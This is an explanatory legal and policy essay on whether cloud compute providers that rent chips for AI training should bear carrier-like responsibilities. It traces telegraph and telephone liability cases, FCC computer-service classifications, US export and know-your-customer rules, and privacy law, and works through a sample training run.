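# Carrying Messages and Renting Computation to Train AI: How They Differ and What Providers Owe

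## What happens when a message is carried and when a model is trained on rented computers?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often train their models on rented computers. The largest models need tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for months. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes the renting to cost, because a data centre of that size needs a large upfront investment and big operators benefit from economies of scale. A company that rents out computing power is called a compute provider, and the best known are Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A training run is a long computation on the provider's machines that adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

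People disagree about how much responsibility the company that owned the computers should bear for a harmful model, and some compare that company to a telephone company. A telephone company is a carrier, meaning that it transmits what other people say. The law mostly does not blame it for threats or fraud that pass over its lines, since it neither composes the words nor listens to them. The carriage analogy is the claim that a compute provider relates to its customers' work as a carrier relates to its customers' messages. Supporters hold that the provider sells general capacity and that customers are responsible for how they use it. Critics reply that the provider's own machines do the work, and that the work produces something lasting and possibly dangerous.

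### Who draws the comparison

In 2008 an inquirer asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, whether renting out computing over the internet counted as exporting. BIS (2009) answered that it did not, because the provider ships and transmits nothing to the user. The provider also does not become the exporter when a foreign customer takes the results abroad, since the customer gets the main benefit. Compliance advisers have since explained this opinion with a telephone analogy, saying that nobody holds AT&T responsible for what a caller says on its network.

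The opinion doesn't mention telephones, though, and its reasoning fits them badly, because BIS excused compute providers on the ground that they transmit nothing to users, and transmitting things to users is a telephone company's whole business. Both businesses are ignorant of their customers' purposes. The inquirer had told BIS that the provider has "no visibility to the actual application run by the customer", but BIS still requires a licence if a provider knows that its service will directly assist a missile project in certain countries, or a chemical or biological weapon anywhere.

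Others compare the cloud to the telephone company to argue that it should have obligations too. They focus on a common carrier's duty to serve the public without unreasonable discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* presents cloud services as the successor to the telephone system, and counts the processing power that trains AI models among the things people now depend on. Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, urged a US Senate subcommittee to consider non-discrimination rules for AI companies modeled on those for telegraphs and telephones, while admitting that the lessons of telecom history are "far from perfect analogs". His proposal concerns companies that sell access to finished models, not those that rent out the computers underneath. David Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, also wrote about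 models in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, an essay for a 2024 symposium. He questioned the comparison, calling telephone networks "merely passive pipes" and observing that a model produces content itself. A compute provider falls somewhere between the pipe and the model, because its machines produce something new but do so on the customer's instructions.

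A rival comparison treats renting a chip as a way of acquiring it. US law restricts sales of advanced chips to China. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes Congressman Josh Gottheimer's complaint that adversaries are "simply renting what they can't buy".

BIS moved in the same direction in November 2026 with a rule on foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judges that the rule materially narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

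Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can shut off rented access at any stage, while nobody can take back a chip after export. In that respect the provider is more like a telephone company, which can disconnect a line, than a chip exporter.

### A telephone call

Suppose one person phones another and they talk for ten minutes. The caller dials, the exchanges find a route, and the other phone rings. Once somebody answers, equipment at the edge of the network turns the sound into digits. The classic standard for this is *Pulse Code Modulation (PCM) of Voice Frequencies* (1988), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It specifies 8,000 measurements of the sound wave per second and eight binary digits (bits) for each measurement, which makes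 64,000 bits per second. At that rate, each speaker's side of the call comes to 38.4 million bits, or about 4.8 megabytes. Many modern networks compress speech further.

A switch holds each measurement of the sound for a small fraction of a second before passing it on, and equipment at the far end turns the digits back into sound. When the speakers hang up, the network frees the capacity for other people and keeps none of the speech. Voicemail and wiretaps are exceptions, but in each case someone has to decide separately to record.

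The carrier does keep a record that the call took place. A US rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Retention of telephone toll records* (2025), requires carriers to keep for 18 months the caller's name, address and number, the number dialled, and the date, time and length of every toll call (a call with its own charge).

The speakers on a call control whom they talk to, what they say and when they stop, while the carrier controls the route and the sound quality. If the call leads to harm, it is because one person acted on what the other said.

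### A training run

Now suppose one company (the developer) wants to train a model with one trillion weights on computers rented from another company (the provider). The training run needs 10^26 arithmetic operations. The provider has a cluster, a group of closely linked computers, with 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second.

It starts with a contract. The developer needs all the chips at once and near one another, so it reserves them well ahead, and the two sides settle the dates, the price and the terms of use. The provider has more say here than at any later point, because it can ask who the developer is and what the machines are for, and it can decline. To know how long to reserve, the developer has to allow for chips that sit waiting for data or for each other. At 40 percent utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed on average, the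 sum is:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

That is about 69 million chip-hours. Providers bill in chip-hours, which Egan and Heim point out can be converted into total operations, so a provider can roughly estimate the size of the run from the invoice alone.

Next the developer copies its data and code onto the provider's storage. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. If the model uses all its weights on every token, 10^26 operations are enough to train on about 17 trillion tokens, or roughly 70 terabytes of text. The developer chose that text and wrote or assembled the code, while the provider supplies the disks and the connection.

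Then the training itself begins, and it consists of one short procedure that the chips repeat a great many times. The code feeds in a batch of text, and the model predicts each next token. The code measures how wrong the predictions were and works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then moves each weight a little in the better direction:

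new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Each chip does a share of the computation, and the chips pool their results over the provider's internal network before the next round. The developer chooses the step size and the order of the data, watches the error fall, and sometimes goes back and changes a setting, but nobody picks the value of any single weight. The provider's chips perform every operation, and its staff replace chips that break.

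With 20,000 chips, breakdowns are routine, and one failure can halt the whole job. The developer's code therefore saves a checkpoint at intervals so that training can resume. The checkpoint contains the weights so far and the running averages that the update procedure uses, and it can be several times the size of the finished model. It is usually stored with the provider, but the developer decides when to save one and may copy it elsewhere. Each checkpoint also contains a working model, though a weaker one than the final version. If a rule made the provider stop a run on day 100, the developer might already have a usable model on its own disks.

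On day 145 the developer has its final weights. At two bytes each, one trillion weights fill two terabytes, about as much data as one side of 417,000 ten-minute calls. A link of ten gigabits per second can move the file in under half an hour. The provider was carrying something from one place to another during that transfer and while the training data was coming in, but not during the months in between.

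The developer may download the weights, run the model for its users on the same provider's machines, or delete the weights. When the contract ends, the provider clears its disks and rents the chips to someone else. Clearing the disks does not affect copies the developer has already downloaded.

### How much the provider does

This is how a fairly ordinary rental works, but providers sell training capacity in several forms, which differ in how much of the run the provider's software and staff handle.

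| Service | The provider's part | The customer's part | Where the weights usually end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare machines | Buildings, power, chips, network, repairs | All software, from the operating system up | Wherever the customer puts them |
| Managed cluster | The same, plus the software that schedules jobs, spots failures and restarts work | Training code, data, settings | On the provider's storage, under the customer's control |
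| Training service | Nearly everything, often including the training code and a starting model | Data, goals, a few settings | Often on the provider's systems, and some customers never receive a copy |

The developer in the 145-day example rents a managed cluster. The analogy to carrying messages sounds most natural for bare machines, where the provider does little beyond keeping the equipment running. It is hardest to defend for a training service, where the provider has written the procedure and may own the model that the customer is adapting. The 2009 BIS opinion partly reflects this difference. It treated supplying computing capacity as outside the export rules, but a provider that gives customers non-public technical help in using that capacity is subject to them. Heim and colleagues include services that leave the customer free to define the work and exclude those that only offer access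 to ready-made models.

Providers include companies such as Meta that mostly supply computing power to themselves. The analogy to carrying messages doesn't apply when a firm trains its own model on its own machines, because there is no customer to hold responsible instead.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Whether a provider is "responsible" is at least three different questions. Suppose a criminal gang gets hold of the model from the 145-day run and uses it to break into a hospital's computers.

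Liability would mean that the provider has to pay the hospital, or face punishment, for harm that others did. It arises only after harm has occurred.

A screening duty would have obliged the provider to identify the developer, keep records of the run or report it, even if the model had never hurt anyone. For example, a January 2026 chip-export rule in the Federal Register makes "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" a condition for shipping certain chips to China, to stop recipients from letting unauthorised parties use them remotely.

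A refusal duty would have required the provider to turn the developer away at the contract stage, or to cut it off on day 60. The November 2026 rule comes close to this for some customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), data centres already supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in China have 90 days to get a licence to continue. The same rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also imposes a screening duty by requiring data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

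A company can bear one of these without the others. Telephone companies keep toll records for the government, yet they are mostly not liable for what callers say and may not choose which callers to serve. Gottheimer's Cloud Security Act would create none of the three, because it would allow but not require providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Heim and colleagues want providers to act as record keepers and verifiers, which is screening, and in some cases as enforcers, which is refusal. They add a fourth role, protecting models against theft, which concerns the provider's own security more than its customers' conduct.

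Whether a compute provider should bear more of any of these than a telephone company does depends on four differences between a phone call and a training run. First, the provider's chips do the developer's work, while a carrier's switches pass speech along. Second, a training run produces something lasting, a two-terabyte model that anyone with a copy can use. Third, some models may give their users the means to do serious harm. Fourth, a telephone company handles millions of calls and has no reason to think about any one of them, but a provider that signs a contract for 69 million chip-hours knows who its customer is and may be able to find out what the customer is building.

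## What do carriers owe for what their customers send?

A telephone company is rarely liable for what callers say, but it has other duties. It has to serve everyone who pays, and governments have also required it to help the police and refuse service to certain customers. Limiting compute providers to a carrier's duties would therefore still leave them with quite a few.

### Serving everybody

Ramzanali traces the common carrier's duty to treat like customers alike back to the Middle Ages at least, and it reached the telegraph almost immediately. Samuel Morse and his partners founded a company to build a line from New York to Washington, and their agreement of May 1845 opened the line "alike to all men" who paid, first come, first served, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station". The agreement is printed in the Magnetic Telegraph Company's *Articles of Association, and Charter from the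 State of Maryland* (1847). Ramzanali attributes these terms to the example of the Post Office and to a dislike of speculators who profited from getting news early.

In 1848 New York passed a law requiring telegraph companies to carry messages impartially, and in 1860 Congress put the same duty on the transcontinental line it subsidised. New York's current statute, *Transmission of dispatches*, still requires telegraph and telephone companies to accept dispatches from "any person" and to send them impartially, in order of arrival. A company that refuses owes the sender $100 each time. The duty had exceptions from early on. According to an 1873 decision of the New York Court of Common Pleas, a company did not have to take dispatches from a competing line.

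Telephone companies came under these rules with very little debate about whether the rules fitted. In 1879, three years after Bell's invention, Connecticut inserted the words "or telephone" after each mention of the telegraph in its statutes. The federal Communications Act of 1934 forbids common carriers to discriminate unreasonably in their charges or services. Whether a business counts as a carrier now depends partly on a federal definition of telecommunications, which covers sending information without changing it.

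A carrier may turn some business away. The U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Minnesota, in *Nye v. Western Union Tel. Co* (1900), compared the telegraph to a railway, which must carry every paying passenger but may exclude one with a contagious disease. The court said a telegraph company likewise had "the right and duty" to refuse a message that was obscene or plainly libellous on its face. But if the company mistakenly refuses a lawful message, the customer can sue.

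### Protection for what customers send

Defamation is a false statement that damages somebody's reputation, and people who repeat it can be liable along with its author. Telegraph clerks read every message they handled and passed it to other clerks, so they seemed to repeat every defamatory message a customer sent. Courts therefore needed a reason not to hold Western Union liable.

The leading case began in September 1936, when somebody brought a 1,461-word telegram to a Western Union office in Boston. It attacked Thomas O'Brien, a candidate for the US Senate and the vice-presidency, and was addressed to Charles Coughlin, the radio priest who had encouraged O'Brien to run. It was signed "Robert Robinson", but nobody ever identified the sender. Western Union transmitted the message within an hour, and O'Brien sued the company for libel. A jury found against him. The US Court of Appeals for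 the First Circuit, in *O'Brien v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1940), upheld the verdict because it found that the company had a privilege, a legal excuse for passing on a statement that would otherwise make it liable.

The court relied on section 612 of the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American law on civil wrongs. Section 612 gives a public utility with a duty to transmit messages a privilege to send even an obviously defamatory one. The utility loses that privilege only if the agents who transmit the message "know or have reason to know" that the sender has no privilege of his own.

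That last condition gives carriers most of their protection, because senders often have a privilege too. A citizen who reports a suspected crime to the police in good faith owes the suspect nothing if the report turns out to be wrong. A clerk who can see that a telegram accuses someone of a crime therefore knows that it is defamatory, but he would also have to know that the sender had no right to make the accusation before the carrier could be liable.

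In the First Circuit's view, a clerk had to work out very little for himself. State courts disagreed about whether a citizen could make honest but false charges against a political candidate, and the judges thought it "preposterous" to expect clerks to know the answer. If the company could be liable at all for routine transmission, it would be in rare cases where the clerk happened to know that the message was spurious or that the sender was acting in bad faith to defame someone.

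Ten years later, in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Lesesne* (1950), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit gave the company somewhat less protection. A man named Willingham had wired a South Carolina health official to say that the official's assistant, Thomas Lesesne, had caused a death and that politicians were covering it up. A jury awarded Lesesne $2,000 against Western Union. The judges agreed that a jury could decide whether the abusive wording alone gave the clerks reason to know that Willingham was acting out of spite.

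They still ordered a new trial, because the jury had also seen abusive telegrams from Willingham about other people. Two of these were sent days or weeks before the message about Lesesne, and the judges thought a company with so many clerks could not practicably remember them. Under telegraph law, then, courts mostly judged what a company knew one message at a time, and a customer's record did not add up to knowledge that the company had to act on. That approach is a poor fit for a company with a single customer on a 145-day contract.

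Telephone companies got stronger protection, in a case that resembles computer rental more than sending a telegram does. On his weekly radio programme in Buffalo, Donald Jackson urged listeners to dial two numbers. Callers heard a recording that accused Leroy Anderson, a bishop, of fathering children by women and girls in his church. Jackson had leased the recording equipment from the telephone company. Anderson complained, and a company manager dialled the number and listened, but the recordings continued. When Anderson sued, an appeals court sided with him, reasoning that a company that ignores such a warning shows reckless disregard for the truth. Judge G. Robert Witmer dissented, and in 1974 the state's highest court adopted his dissent and reversed the decision.

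In *Anderson v New York Telephone Co*, Witmer argued first that the company had not published anything. A telegraph company's staff take a message from the sender and pass it on, whereas a telephone caller speaks directly to the listener over the company's equipment. He compared the company to someone who rents out a typewriter or loudspeaker system, who is not liable "even if the lessor is informed about the nature of the message". He also argued that the company would keep its privilege even if it had published the recordings. Anderson had denied the charges and produced a letter from the welfare department, but he had also conceded that many other details were accurate. At most this gave the company grounds to suspect that Jackson was lying, which fell short of reason to know it.

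Two of the judges who reversed the decision in the New York Court of Appeals' *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co.* (1974) preferred to rest on the first argument alone. In a concurring opinion, they gave the example of IBM, which would not be liable for a libel typed on a leased typewriter even if it had notice of the libel. IBM was never a common carrier and could choose its customers freely, so the typewriter argument doesn't depend on common carriage. It protects a company because the owner of a rented machine takes no part in what the customer does with it. A compute provider could use that argument without claiming to be a carrier, but it would have to deal with another passage in the same opinion, which contrasts the telephone company with media that put out information "after processing it in one way or another".

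All these cases concern defamation. Criminal law usually reaches the same result for a different reason: it generally punishes helpers who know of a crime and mean to assist it, and a company connecting a call seldom does either. Suppliers accused of helping customers infringe copyright face separate rules, which the Supreme Court considered in *Cox v. Sony*. Parcel carriers also differ from companies that carry messages, because the objects they move can be dangerous in themselves.

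### Five reasons for the protection

Judges have defended the carrier's protection on many grounds, and Witmer alone listed ten. Most of them come down to five.

1. *The carrier may not pick its customers.* The law obliges it to send the message, so it would be unfair to punish it for sending the message. A company that had to censor would also face lawsuits from both sides, from the sender if it refused or delayed and from the victim if it didn't.

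2. *The carrier does not know the content.* This is truest of telephones, where no employee hears the call. Telegraph clerks did see the words, but they counted them to work out the price, and a clerk who noticed an accusation still had no idea whether it was true.

3. *Privacy law forbids the carrier to look.* The judge in Nye's case described telegraph staff as "bound to secrecy". Customers could enforce this. As Judge Wilbur recounted, Hershell Aldridge sued Western Union for revealing the contents of a 1931 telegram from his divorced wife, and a jury found in his favour. The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 bars telephone companies from random listening except to check the quality of the service. The law protects the words of a call much more strictly than the record that the call took place, which is why carriers can keep billing records.

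4. *Volume makes checking impractical.* Western Union's Boston offices handled 72,626 messages on the day of the telegram to Coughlin. One minute's thought about each would have taken 1,210 hours, or the full working day of about 150 clerks. The judges added that sending doubtful messages up to the legal department would show the libel to more people than simply delivering it.

5. *The public depends on the service.* Speed was the whole point of a telegram, and a company afraid of lawsuits would delay or refuse many lawful messages. Witmer imagined a party whose campaign workers telephone voters to criticise an official. If the official's complaint were enough to make the company investigate and disconnect, the company would become a public censor, and a ruling after the election would come too late to help.

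Only some of these reasons applied in Anderson's case. The telephone company knew what the recordings contained because its manager had listened to them, and with only two telephone numbers involved, volume was not a problem. The court still protected the company, which leaves the duty to serve, the subscriber's freedom from monitoring, the public's reliance on the telephone and the point about typewriters as possible reasons. In Lesesne's case, the duty to serve applied in full and volume was as much of a problem as usual, but Western Union still had to face a jury over what its clerks had reason to know. Knowledge mattered much more for telegraphs, whose staff took part in sending the message, than for telephones.

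The lower-court judges who sided with Anderson reasonably replied that a recording that plays for weeks, unlike a telegram, gives the company time to act. They thought it would not be a great burden for the company to ask the customer whether the accusations had any basis. Witmer conceded that the company had some opportunity to investigate, but pointed out that Jackson kept changing the recordings, so each version would need a new inquiry. He also argued that a telephone company should not decide which accusations are true.

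He also pointed out that the victim of a libel can answer it in public and sue the person who made it. Victims of most harms can sue the wrongdoer, at least in theory, but a public answer only helps against harm done by words.

### What carriers must do anyway

Carriers have never been entirely neutral. The Maryland act that incorporated Morse's company required it to send officials' messages about war, riot or crime immediately, at the ordinary price. An employee who refused to send one risked a fine and imprisonment. Later duties go further, and three of them matter most for comparing carriers with compute providers.

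Since 1961 a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1084(d), has required a carrier to cut off a line after a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that a customer is using or will use the line for illegal gambling information. *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.*, a 1963 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, involved a company that played recorded horse-racing information to callers. The Justice Department wrote to Illinois Bell on 25 April 1962 and suggested five days' notice. Two days later Illinois Bell told the customer its service would end on 5 May. The customer sued on 4 May, and the court kept the lines open while it heard the case.

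The judges rejected a complaint that the statute was too vague and explained that the side seeking the cut-off must prove illegal use. The carrier doesn't have to investigate or decide who is right, and the statute shields it from damages for obeying the notice. This solves the problem of lawsuits from both sides that the telegraph judges worried about.

Carriers must also help with lawful surveillance. According to Lawrence, they comply with proper requests for wiretaps, call logs and location data under a set of federal statutes. The three largest US mobile operators together receive thousands of requests a day, and carriers run dedicated service centres to answer them. The duty also creates a security risk. Ramzanali reports that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, broke into at least eight US carriers and reached the systems they use for wiretap requests, which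 let it intercept the calls and texts of prominent politicians.

The heaviest recent duties concern illegal robocalls, automated calls that often display a false number. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, describes the existing rules in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). The company where a call starts must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep its customers from making illegal calls, including knowing who those customers are. On internet-based networks, it generally attaches a digital signature to each call, graded by how much the company knows about the customer and the customer's right to use the number. Every company must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies that pass it calls are not sending illegal traffic in bulk.

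Companies that don't help trace suspicious calls can lose their access to the network. When investigators ask about a call, each company in the chain has 24 hours to reply. In November 2026 the FCC banned eight companies that had ignored several of these requests, as Telecompaper reported in *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). All other companies on US networks had two days from 13 November to stop accepting calls from the eight.

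| What the carrier faces | Kind of responsibility | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a customer's defamatory message | Liability, in rare cases | For telegraphs, a clerk's knowledge or reason to know that the sender has no right to send it |
| Cutting off a gambling line | Refusal duty | Written notice from law enforcement |
| Helping with wiretaps and records requests | Closest to a screening duty | A lawful request |
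| Knowing customers and tracing illegal calls | Screening duty | A new or renewing customer, or a trace request |
| Keeping illegal callers and banned companies off the network | Refusal duty | What screening turns up, or an FCC order |

Wiretap assistance fits the scheme least well, because the carrier hands over information the government requests and does not look for suspects itself. None of the screening duties requires a company to listen to all its calls. They rely on identities, numbers and traffic, so they mostly preserve the privacy of conversations and avoid the problem of checking millions of messages. However, the robocall rules do weaken the carrier's obligation to serve everyone, because a company that must keep out illegal callers has to judge some customers before they place any calls.

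The FCC already recommends that companies be cautious about letting anyone place very large numbers of calls. Its April 2026 proposal, *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls*, would go further, borrowing from the rules that make banks identify their customers. Telephone companies would collect every new customer's name, address, government identification number and a second telephone number, and would ask high-volume customers how they intend to use the service. The proposed base penalty is $2,500 per call, according to Mondaq's *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines in the Expanded Know Your Customer Rulemaking Proceeding* (2026).

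A penalty of that kind makes a screening duty harder to distinguish from liability for what customers do. The company would formally be paying for its own poor checks, but the penalty would grow with the harm its customer did, and 10,000 illegal calls could cost it $25 million. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association whose members include telephone companies, responded by defending the existing "flexible approach", under which each company chooses its own measures as long as they work.

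## How did the law come to separate carrying information from processing it?

Telegraph and telephone law developed around companies that did nothing with a message except deliver it. In the 1960s, computers began to appear inside the telephone network and at the ends of its lines, and the FCC had to decide which uses of a computer counted as carriage. In 1966 it opened the first of three Computer Inquiries on this question.

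Companies were soon selling computation over telephone lines. *All About Remote Computing Services*, an industry survey from the 1970s, summarised the offerings of 97 such companies. One common arrangement, remote batch processing, let customers send in data, start a program and receive the results remotely. A training run on a rented cluster works in much the same way. People at the time talked of a future "computer utility", and the law professor Susan Crawford points out in CircleID's *Battling Over Clouds* that this is now called cloud computing.

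### Data processing and message switching

The FCC was mainly worried about AT&T, whose Bell System dominated American telephony. Crawford describes a fear that telephone companies would use their control of the lines to take over the young and competitive data processing business. They might also have shifted the costs of their computer ventures onto telephone customers. Neither worry was about harm that a customer's computation might do to others.

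The rules that ended the first inquiry in 1971 separated two uses of a computer. The federal appeals court in Washington later summarised them in *Computer and Communications Industry Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982). In message switching, a computer directs a message to its destination and "the content of the message remains unaltered". The FCC kept message switching under common-carrier regulation and left data processing, which meant using a computer to process information in other ways, to the market. According to History of Computer Communications, everybody agreed that data processing lacked the economies of scale that made the telephone exchange a natural monopoly, a business that one company can run more cheaply than several.

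A carrier that wanted to sell data processing had to set up a separate company with its own accounts, staff and equipment. AT&T could not sell it even that way, because the FCC believed that a 1956 antitrust settlement confined the company to regulated communications. Crawford reports Steve Bickerstaff's argument that nobody could run a computer utility under these rules, because the Bell System was barred and everyone else would have depended on Bell for lines and risked becoming a regulated carrier by supplying transmission. The argument is too strong if it covers every kind of rented computing, since the survey found 97 companies selling some, but it may explain why nobody built a service on the scale of the modern cloud.

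The FCC planned to judge mixed services one by one, according to which function predominated, but this went badly. In 1975 AT&T proposed to sell the Dataspeed 40/4, a terminal that could do some of the work that had required a central computer when the FCC wrote its rules. Opponents said it was really a data processing product. The FCC decided in 1977 that it was mainly a communications device, after customers had gone without it for two years.

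### Basic and enhanced services

The FCC opened a second inquiry in 1976 and finished it in 1980. It concluded that communications and data processing were so intertwined that no "enduring line of demarcation" between them was possible, so it classified services by what the customer was buying instead of by the kind of processing. A basic service sold "pure transmission capability" over a path that left the customer's information essentially alone. Any service that offered more than this over the network was an enhanced service.

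Under the FCC's rule a service could be enhanced in any of three ways:

- it used computer processing that acted on the format, content, code or protocol of what the customer sent;
- it gave the customer additional, different or restructured information;
- it let the customer interact with stored information.

A training run would probably qualify on all three counts. The chips process the content of the developer's text, the developer gets back different information in the form of weights, and the developer can return to its stored checkpoints at any time.

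The FCC then had to decide whether to regulate enhanced services, which combined communications with data processing. It thought the only workable options were to regulate all of them as common carriage or none, and it chose none. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision. A common carrier undertakes "to carry for all people indifferently", while sellers of enhanced services tailor them to particular customers and decide individually whether to serve them and on what terms. The FCC also thought that competition would keep prices reasonable, and that sorting services case by case would deter new entrants and waste its staff's time. The court added that even if some enhanced services did amount to common carriage, the FCC could decline to regulate them where it couldn't feasibly separate them from the rest.

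AT&T could now sell enhanced services, but only through a separate subsidiary. Other carriers could sell them directly if they charged themselves the public price for the transmission they used. Carriers that owned lines also had to offer transmission to rival sellers of enhanced services on the same terms. All these obligations came from owning the network, so a company that only processed data had none of them.

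### Carriers change signals too

Carriers alter signals, as computers do, so alteration alone can't distinguish the two. Even a telephone network turns speech into digits and back. Data networks do more, cutting a customer's data into packets, attaching a header (a kind of address label) to each, sending them separately and reassembling them on arrival.

Protocol conversion was the hardest case for the FCC. A protocol is a set of conventions for formatting and exchanging data, and two machines that use different protocols need something in between to convert one into the other. Conversion changes the form of the data but not its meaning. The FCC nevertheless classed it as an enhanced service, with three exceptions. The first was for signals between a customer and the network itself, such as those that set up a call. The second was for conversions that kept customers' old equipment working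 while a carrier introduced new technology. The third was for conversions inside the network that the carrier reversed before delivery. In that case the service remained basic because the user saw no net change.

AT&T tested these rules with frame relay, a fast way of sending data between distant office networks in units called frames. Common carriers had to file public prices for basic services. To avoid this, AT&T argued that frame relay was an enhanced service. Its network altered the headers on customers' frames and discarded frames that contained errors. It also discarded frames when a customer sent data faster than its contract allowed and there was no spare capacity. AT&T said customers therefore received "different" information from what had been sent.

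In *In the Matter of Independent Data Communications Manufacturers Association, Inc* (1995), the FCC rejected the argument that frame relay counted as processing. The headers helped route the data, and the data inside the frames arrived intact. AT&T discarded frames to run its network efficiently, not as a service customers paid for, and the customer's own equipment detected missing frames and requested them again. The FCC gave AT&T 60 days to file prices for basic frame relay, whether or not it also sold protocol conversion to the same customers.

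The FCC treated companies that didn't own lines more leniently. Some leased lines from carriers and resold them together with protocol conversion. Under what the FCC called the contamination theory, the enhanced part of such an offering made all of it enhanced, so these resellers escaped carrier regulation altogether. A company's treatment depended on whether it controlled the network as well as on what it did to the data.

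The useful part of the 1995 decision for a training run is its comparison of what a customer sends in with what comes out. A carrier can do a great deal of computing as long as the receiver ends up with what the sender sent. In a training run, the developer sends in text and pays to get back weights, and no later step turns the weights back into the text.

### The 1996 definitions

Congress adopted the FCC's distinction under new names in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Telecommunications means transmitting information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content of the information as sent and received". A company that offers this to the public for a fee provides a telecommunications service. An information service offers customers a "capability" for working with information over telecommunications. The Act lists eight kinds of work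 that count, among them "generating", "storing", "processing", "transforming" and "retrieving" information. The full definition, reproduced in OMB.report's *Petitions for LATA Association Changes by Independent Telephone Companies*, excludes the use of such capabilities to manage a telecommunications system, so a carrier can route calls by computer and remain a carrier.

The Act treats a company as a common carrier only for its telecommunications services. A telephone company that rented out AI chips would still be a common carrier for its calls, but not for its chip rentals.

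The stages of the 145-day run divide up as follows.

| Stage | What happens to the information | Closest statutory term |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the training data in | It arrives unchanged | Telecommunications |
| Keeping data and checkpoints on disk | It stays available to the developer | "Storing" and "retrieving" |
| Training | Text goes in and weights come out | "Processing" and "transforming", and probably "generating" |
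| Downloading the weights | They arrive unchanged | Telecommunications |

Transferring data in and results out does not make the provider a carrier, because information services by definition reach customers over telecommunications and so always involve some transmission. Likewise, a telephone company that offers voicemail is still a telephone company, even though voicemail stores information and may be an information service in its own right.

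In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati, read the word "capability" to mean that a company can provide an information service without manipulating any information itself, as long as it gives customers the means to do so. A provider of bare machines therefore can't argue that it falls outside this category because the customer's software does the processing. For this purpose, it makes no difference whether the provider supplies bare machines or a complete training service.

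The same opinion quotes an FCC list of ways in which online services "transform" and "process" information, including cloud computing and machine learning. The judges said everyone agreed with the list. The case was about internet access, so this is a passing remark rather than a ruling on training clusters, but a provider would probably struggle to argue that these services don't process information.

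### Internet access is not carriage either

The dispute before the Sixth Circuit concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow traffic based on its content or source. The FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers. It classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed itself in 2018 and did so again in 2024. The D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 and 2018 classifications, because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so the Sixth Circuit had to decide the best reading for itself.

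On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit held that broadband is an information service. Broadband customers can retrieve films, posts and search results stored on other companies' computers, and "retrieving" information is one of the capabilities the statute lists in defining an information service. The FCC objected that a telephone caller also retrieves information from the person at the other end, so on this reading telephone companies would stop being carriers too. The judges answered that "information" in the statute means something recorded in a tangible form, such as computer data, which excludes what is in a speaker's mind.

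The FCC's objection has some force, because internet providers mostly move other people's data without changing it. The judges did not rely on any alteration by the provider, and they declined to consider the extra functions the industry had cited, such as looking up website addresses. After this ruling, a company can do almost nothing but pass data along unaltered and still not be a carrier under federal communications law. Anyone who argues that compute providers deserve heavier responsibility because they aren't carriers has to explain why home internet companies don't deserve it too.

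The FCC now has no general direct role in regulating broadband service unless Congress gives it one (Inside Global Tech, *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules*, 2025). State net neutrality laws remain in effect (Broadband Breakfast, *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*). Groups that had defended the federal rules announced in August 2025 that they would not take the case to the Supreme Court. The Sixth Circuit's ruling also removed likely protections for customers. The privacy organisation EPIC had expected the rules to stop internet providers from selling location data without consent (*Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs*, 2025).

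US copyright law and the European Union's Digital Services Act use a similar no-modification test for another purpose, which is to shield networks from liability for material they merely pass along.

### A privacy category for rented computers

Congress had already given rented computing its own legal category in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits what companies may disclose about data they hold for others. The act separates electronic communication services, such as email, from a "remote computing service", which it defines as providing the public with "computer storage or processing services" by means of an electronic communications system. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* still contained those words in March 2026. The definition fits rented training capacity well, as long as the company offers it to the public and not just to one partner under a private deal.

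A remote computing service must not knowingly disclose the contents of communications that it holds for a customer solely to store or process them. The U.S. Code extends this duty to contents "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent in. Read literally, that could cover the weights of a model trained on uploaded text, although Congress wrote the words long before such weights existed. The duty does not apply if the customer has authorised the provider to look at the contents for other purposes, and it has exceptions, including one for lawful government demands. Still, one of the five reasons for protecting carriers is that privacy law keeps them out of their customers' messages, and that reason partly applies to compute providers too.

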